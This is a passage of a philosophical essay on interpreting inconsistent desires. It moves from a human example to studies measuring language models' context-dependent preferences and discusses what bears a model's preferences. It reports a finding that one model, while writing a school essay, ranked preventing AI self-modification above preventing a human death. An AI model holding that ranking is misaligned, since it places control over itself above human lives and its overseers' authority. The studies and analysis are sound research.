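So Derek buys Ruth dinner and ignores the collection, although his desire is the same throughout. His two degrees of belief have to concern the same person. If he thought only that friends usually return favours and colleagues usually don't, his beliefs would be consistent, and he wouldn't need two fragments. Ruth is a good test because she is both a friend and a colleague.

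Derek's desires might be fragmented too. Philosophers have developed the theory of fragmented desires much less than that of fragmented beliefs. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan asks whether the models would be access tables with values in place of information, and what it would take for fragmented values to be rational. Conflicting desires can persist after a person notices them, so Derek may still want to share with Ruth in the evening and, when he is at the office, to keep his money. If he shrugs when we point out the conflict, that is therefore evidence against fragmented beliefs but not against fragmented desires.

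### Evidence for separate fragments

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that fragments are real, separate stores of information in the mind, and that changing an irrelevant feature of the setting can change which store a person uses. Part of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one place that a bell means food, and salivates at the sound. Experimenters then ring the bell without food in a second place until the dog stops salivating. When the dog goes back to the first place, it salivates at the bell again. This also happens in people, and researchers have found this recovery even after 160 trials without the reward.

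This result supports the most distinctive prediction about Derek. If a conversation in a pub convinces him that he is unfair to his colleagues, he may sincerely resolve to change and still ignore the next email back at his desk. If we attribute a single body of belief to him, we should expect the conversation to change his behaviour everywhere. But conditioning is very different from forming a considered view of one's colleagues, so the experiments make the prediction plausible but don't show that Derek will behave this way.

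In another experiment, by Johnson and Seifert, people read 13 messages about a fire in a warehouse. The fifth mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth corrected this. After a ten-minute distraction, the participants answered questions about the fire. Over 90 per cent of those who read the correction remembered it, but 90 per cent still referred to the paint or gas in their answers. When asked why the fire was so intense, one participant mentioned "the pressurized cylinders".

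Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people held contradictory beliefs in separate fragments, and used one when asked about causes and the other when asked about corrections. That is possible, but the messages had retracted the only obvious cause of the fire without giving another, so some participants may have been guessing, as people do when they have to answer a question.

People's repeated guesses are harder to explain without fragments. Vul and Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was usually more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart, because the errors partly cancelled out, as they do when two people guess. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that if each guess drew on everything the person knew,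 a second guess should only add error. The result therefore favours the view that people consult different parts of what they know at different times, although random variation within a single store of knowledge might have a similar effect.

### How many fragments

The main objection to fragmentation is that it can fit any behaviour. Suppose we have seen Derek give or refuse on 20 occasions. If we allow a separate fragment for each occasion, we can fit any of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns, but only by listing what he did. Egan calls the need for limits on fragments an urgent question, and thinks there should be some behaviour that would show an agent's beliefs and desires weren't guiding that behaviour.

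The objection is much weaker if we say in advance when each fragment is active. Suppose Derek has one fragment for friends and one for the office, and each either always leads him to give or always leads him to refuse. We can then fit only four of the million patterns. If his behaviour matches one of the four, we have learned something, and we can predict what he will do on the twenty-first occasion. Elga and Rayo similarly say that an access table should divide situations finely enough to account for most of what a person is rationally disposed to do, but coarsely enough to remain a systematic description. A new fragment is therefore justified only if it improves predictions about cases we haven't yet seen.

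Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that any fragment can do this. Fragmentationists say that if you believe something, you will act on it when the fragment containing that belief is active. But if "active" just means "guiding what you do", the claim is only that you will act on the belief when you act on it. We could avoid this circularity by discovering what makes people use a particular belief, such as a recent reminder. Norby replies that those discoveries would explain everything the fragments were meant to explain, so we could drop the fragments.

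He also points out that memories don't seem to come in blocks. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind what someone knows about octopuses but not what she knows about spiders, even if the same memory system stores both. And a person who merely accepts something, like the mushroom picker, also acts on it in some circumstances, so she would believe it if belief required no more than that.

Norby is right that relabelling a change in behaviour as a change of fragment explains nothing. But fragmentation, unlike separate reminders, can imply that many attitudes change together. If being at the office makes Derek meaner with money, more suspicious of favours and less willing to give up his time, and all three change when he leaves, it is reasonable to attribute a distinct set of attitudes to him at work. If the only change is that emails go unanswered, we should look for an explanation specific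 to emails. Schwarz regards fragmentation as a promising account of why people fail to put together what they know, but also as "a crude simplification", which seems fair given the evidence so far.

### When the mixed pattern is the answer

So far, we have assumed that if we look hard enough, we will find out whether Derek wants to be generous. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that such questions always have a yes-or-no answer. His paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often behave as if they thought otherwise. These are "in-between" cases, in which it isn't quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that she lacks it.

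On Schwitzgebel's view, believing something is being disposed to act, think and feel roughly as people expect a believer to. Someone may match this stereotype in some respects and not in others. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, discuss Schwitzgebel's case of Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, complains to his wife and starts to plan another route, but then sets off for the bridge anyway. Schwitzgebel would say that once we have described all this, there is no further fact about whether Ben really believes that the bridge is closed. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would be more likely to say that he has two beliefs. Unlike Schwitzgebel's answer, which commits us only to the pattern of dispositions, theirs commits us to two separate stores in Ben's head.

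Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* extends the account to desires and values, and it fits Derek well. "He is generous with friends and mean at work" may be a better answer than "he is generous" or "he is mean", and it is just as informative as the profiles from the summer camp. Being an in-between case therefore isn't the same as having no settled desire, because the mixture can be stable.

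Schwitzgebel raises a difficulty for his own view in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015). Something usually seems to have gone wrong with a person who half believes that a bridge is closed, but not with someone who is outgoing in some settings and shy in others. The reason may be that conflicting beliefs, unlike conflicting desires, guarantee a mistake. If so, mixed desires are more like mixed extraversion than mixed beliefs. Derek can be generous in one place and mean in another without making a mistake, unless he also thinks that he ought to treat everyone alike.

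### An order for trying the explanations

An interpreter should start with the explanations that are easiest to refute, so that if one is wrong, the interpreter finds out quickly. This order doesn't reflect how likely the explanations are.

1. Watch the old situations again. If Derek has stopped treating his friends, his desire has probably changed, though someone like Alice, whose wants shift as a temptation gets closer, may change back. If he acts differently each time, there may be no pattern to explain.
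2. Look for different beliefs and options. We can test these by giving him information or cash, without knowing anything more about what he wants.
3. Try a conditional desire, provided it depends on something a person could care about, such as friendship. It should then carry over to new cases like Ruth's.
4. Look for an error with a cause that we can check, such as forgotten emails. Without such a cause, we could call any inconvenient behaviour a mistake. If the situations differ only in a way that nobody cares about, as with choosing and pricing bets, this step should come before the third.
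5. Divide Derek into fragments only if he treats the same person or question differently in different situations, and several of his attitudes change together. Each fragment brings its own beliefs or desires and a rule for when it is active, so it can fit more patterns and needs more evidence.
6. If all of this fails, describe the mixed pattern, or conclude that he has no settled desire if there is no pattern. An interpreter who stops here too early may miss an explanation that would have told her what Derek will do about Ruth's present.

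## Language models whose preferences shift with context

Researchers can start the same language model from the same state thousands of times, change one detail of the situation and compare the choices. This is close to rerunning Derek's year to see what he would have given if Ruth had joined a different firm, which nobody can do. Smolin and Wilder ran such tests for beliefs, and several other groups have run them for preferences.

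### A ranking of five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten with each outcome first, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

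They then looked for utilities that would account for the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency, and the chance that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has an average utility of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the distance is 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.71, and the model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time.

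The researchers mainly tested whether the fitted utilities predicted choices between pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of these choices correctly, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy tended to rise with a model's score on a test of general knowledge. Cycles became rarer, making up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. In a large model, a probe could predict the choices from the activations almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

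The models could easily have failed this test. Each outcome appears in many pairs under a single description, so the emptiness problem doesn't arise, and a model with no stable ranking would have produced many cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. However, the models made all these choices in similar settings with little context. The researchers checked that the results survived translating the questions, rewording them and adding unrelated text, but none of these changes gives a model a reason to choose differently.

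### The same choice inside a task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) embedded the choices in writing tasks. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and let it reason for a few hundred words before choosing. In a fifth, neutral condition, the models got only the question.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on matters of taste, such as which has "cooler people", and on two more factual questions, about democracy and life expectancy. The researchers tested whether a model's choices on each question differed between each pair of tasks. Across the five models, they differed significantly in 37 per cent of the comparisons. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also measured the effect of rewording the prompts and of changing the temperature, a setting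 that controls how random the output is:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5 per cent of comparisons, so the effect of the task isn't noise. All five models also ranked countries of the Global South higher, relative to their own averages, when writing a video script and lower in the neutral condition.

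The second experiment repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes. The broad order hardly changed, and the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. In the news, Reddit and neutral conditions, it didn't do so for any region.

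Trhlik and colleagues also divided one outcome's utility by another's to calculate exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure needs some caution because ratios of utilities depend on the zero point, which the researchers set at "no change". If an outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.2, its rate against everything else doubles, although the model still assigns it little value.

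The simplest explanation of the shifts is that the task affects which choice is appropriate. Someone helping a friend with a video script picks a country that suits the video, and we wouldn't conclude that her tastes had changed. The models may similarly have one desire, to write what the user wants, and beliefs about what that is that vary with the task. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a change in the models' own preferences.

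That explanation works less well for life expectancy, since the right answer is the same in a school essay and a video script. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about it differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between tasks, a higher rate than for its answers on matters of taste. So part of what looks like a shift in preferences may be a shift in how a model answers questions of any kind. The ranking of self-modification above a death is harder to explain in either way, and is the most likely to reflect a different set of preferences. We could test this by asking the model, after it has finished the essay, which of the two it would prevent if the choice were real. If it reversed its answer, the ranking probably applied only to the essay.

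### Making one option better

Incoherence can also appear when the setting stays the same. If a model prefers a plain mug to a parrot and a beautiful mug to a plain one, it should prefer the beautiful mug to the parrot. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" on this principle. For each ladder, they took an outcome from the earlier list and wrote three worse and three better versions of it, changing one property each time. A model then compared each of the seven versions with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. The model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when both are compared with the same outcome.

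The researchers tested 16 configurations, some of them the same model with and without reasoning. When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. But when they compared a ladder's versions with other outcomes, on average only 59.5 per cent of the sequences never fell. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 per cent.

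| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version, so coherence on this test doesn't simply increase with scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

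A model that never chooses the mug, however beautiful the mug is, also passes, so a high score is less impressive than it seems. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, but its choices showed a reliable trend up the ladder in only 58 per cent of sequences, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its success may come from ignoring the improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues give two arguments that the failures aren't noise, but neither is strong. The first is that models usually chose decisively. But the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness between trials, so an arbitrary reaction to one version's wording would recur every time and look decisive. The second is that the failures were concentrated in certain subjects. Without reasoning, models passed 68 per cent of sequences about life and species and only 38 per cent of those about personal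 freedom. However, noise is more likely to change a choice when two options are close in value, so it needn't affect all subjects equally. There were also only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

The failures look more like errors around one rough ranking than like a second set of preferences. A version's place on its ladder was a good guide to choices the researchers had held back, which suggests that the models respond to the improvements. Reasoning often helps, which also suggests that the failures are errors, as when someone corrects a sum by working through it slowly. But the setting is the same for a plain mug and a beautiful one, so we can't excuse a reversal by saying that the model was responding to a relevant feature of its task.

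### Deciding and arguing

The form of an answer may matter as much as its setting. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions with long arguments in five families of small open models. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should tell people publicly about her health. Each option had a list of values that the models didn't see, such as honesty and courage for disclosure, and privacy and independence for silence. The researchers used a model's decisions to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 301 values, applying a method used to rate individual players from the results of team games.

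For the long answers, the researchers asked the models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, putting the values they most preferred first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. Each value's position was the number of the argument where it first appeared, divided by the total number of arguments. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments about one dilemma and the sixth of ten about another, its average position was 0.4. The model seemed to favour values with lower averages more.

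The two measures were only weakly correlated. Long answers of different lengths didn't agree well with each other either, although answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with answers that had five. Training the models to behave as assistants made decisions and arguments somewhat more consistent.

To see how much of this was chance, Nair and Wang generated ten long answers for each dilemma at a high temperature and compared the value rankings they implied. The rankings were significantly correlated for most models, so the order of the arguments isn't just noise. But the weak link with decisions is poor evidence of two sets of preferences, because the two may not measure the same thing. A person might open with the argument that is most persuasive or easiest to state, and still decide on other grounds. The decisions are also only indirect evidence of how a model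 ranks 301 values, since a model that tells Emma to speak up may care about honesty and not at all about courage. Similarly, when people chose between bets and priced them, much of the apparent conflict came from the way they were asked.

### Three candidates for the bearer

So far, "the model" has meant whatever made the choices. With Derek there was one man at the office and at dinner. With a language model there are several things that might have the preferences:

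- **The network's weights:** the billions of numbers that training fixes, which are the same in every conversation.
- **One conversation:** the exchange that begins with a user's first message, in which earlier text affects later answers.
- **A persona:** a character with a recognisable manner and aims, such as a company's usual assistant, which can turn up in millions of conversations.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a version of the second. He describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret them as believing or wanting things without settling whether they really do. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that he considers the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance and the thread of a conversation as candidates for what we talk to, and prefers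 the thread.

The hardware is a poor candidate because a conversation with a language model can move between machines and continue uninterrupted. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world, though the customer deals with a single cart that keeps its contents.

Attributing mental states to the persona has the advantage of explaining what separate conversations have in common. Chalmers describes users who believe that a being they call something like "Aura" has emerged over weeks or months of interaction, with her own beliefs and projects. They don't mean the weights, which also produce countless characters unlike Aura, and they don't think she ends when they close a window. But if she remembers last week only because the program stores notes or the user pastes in old messages, her continuity depends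 on a longer thread that connects the conversations. A stranger could meet a character with the same name and manner but none of those memories, and it isn't clear whether that character would be Aura.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a persona could want anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views: the network has the persona's mental states, it simulates them, or the persona is a character in a fiction that the network generates. The paper defends the third view. We can predict a novel's next chapter from what its heroine wants without inferring that she exists, so successfully predicting a chatbot's behavior from its persona's desires doesn't refute fictionalism.

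Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give prediction and explanation more weight as evidence. On their "objective interpretationism", an agent has exactly the beliefs and desires in the best theory of its behaviour, just as tectonic plates are real because the best geological theory includes them. If the best theory of what chatbots write attributed desires to a persona, those desires would be real. A fictionalist can reply that the best theory attributes to the network only a tendency to continue the story, and that the desires are part of the story.

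### Removing a conflict by changing the bearer

The choice of bearer determines whether the experiments found any conflict. Here is how it affects Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings of self-modification and the mug and parrot cycle:

| Bearer | Different rankings in the essay and the news article | Prefers plain mug to parrot, fine mug to plain mug, and parrot to fine mug |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One bearer with conflicting preferences | One bearer with a cycle |
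| One conversation | Two bearers who disagree | A cycle only if one conversation would make all three choices |
| Persona | A conflict if the same assistant writes both | One bearer with a cycle |

A defender of the persona could say that each task creates a new character. This is reasonable for the video script, because the model has to speak in the first person as the user. But Trhlik and colleagues chose tasks over explicit role-play because a task doesn't tell the model to be someone else. A reporter who also writes school essays is still one person, and inventing a separate essayist only because the essay's ranking differs doesn't explain why it differs.

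This is the emptiness problem again. Labelling every outcome with its menu made any choices between pairs transitive, and assigning every choice to its own bearer would make any choices coherent. The remedy is similar too, in that we need to decide which choices belong to one bearer before we look for conflicts, using some connection other than agreement. Conversations pass this test because earlier messages affect later ones and nothing carries over to a separate conversation unless someone arranges it. "Whatever makes the choices in school essays" fails because those choices come from thousands of conversations with no such link.

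We also have to keep the same bearer when the results make the model look coherent. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each choice independently, so if every conversation is a separate bearer, none of them made more than one of those choices, and the utility function seems to belong to none of them. We could still attribute it to a single conversation, since an interpreter should care about dispositions as well as actual choices. All the conversations start from the same state, so we can use the others to infer what this one would have chosen if the user had asked about a different pair. But the same reasoning applies to the ladders, so if one conversation has the ranking because it would have made those choices, it also has the cycles.

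Asking all three questions in one conversation would be a more direct test, but not a decisive one. The model could read its earlier answers and make the later ones fit, much as a person avoids contradicting what she has just said. The answers would then be coherent, but the model might not have had coherent preferences before it gave the first one.

The need for prediction limits the move further. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) hold that attitudes explain behaviour well when the explanation is simpler than the alternatives and stays accurate across situations that might have arisen. Positing a million bearers with one preference each would fit the data but yield no predictions about the next conversation. Positing a single bearer whose preferences depend on the task might predict it very well. That would be a conditional desire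 like Derek's, and we could attribute it to the weights or to a persona without fragmentation.

There may still be more than one acceptable bearer of these preferences. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things* treats each conversation as its own subject of interpretation for practical purposes, without assuming a lasting self or taking a view on whether it has a mind. This suits a user who wants to know what the chatbot will do next. A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider everything the weights might produce, because dangerous choices matter whichever conversation they occur in.

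### Choices without reasons

Once we have chosen a bearer, we still have to decide what to do with the cycles that remain. We can look for a hidden reason, call the choices irrational, or stop explaining them by beliefs and desires. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026), Browning and Theunissen compare this with an old difficulty in the social sciences, where researchers studying another culture meet behaviour that makes no sense to them and have to decide whether they have misunderstood it or it is irrational. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic, pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, and argue that these also help us see when a language model's behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

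Pluralism seems right for the experiments on preferences, because one model can need several kinds of explanation. If it picks a livelier country for a video script, its aim and its view of the audience can explain the choice. If it prefers the fine mug to the plain one but would trade only the fine one for a parrot, we can call that irrational, provided we have good evidence that it has a ranking to violate. If it picks whatever comes first, we should explain the choice by the position of the options. A desire to choose option A would fit the answers, but that desire would be like Herb's interest in which other shares were on the list.

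How we should read the fitted utilities depends on which of these explanations applies. Suppose a model choosing between a mug and a parrot always picks the first option. Over 20 trials, ten in each order, it will choose each of them ten times, and the method will record something close to indifference. But someone who is really indifferent between the two should choose a noticeably better mug over the parrot, whichever option comes first. If the model still picks the first option after we improve the mug, its even split was not evidence that it valued the two equally.
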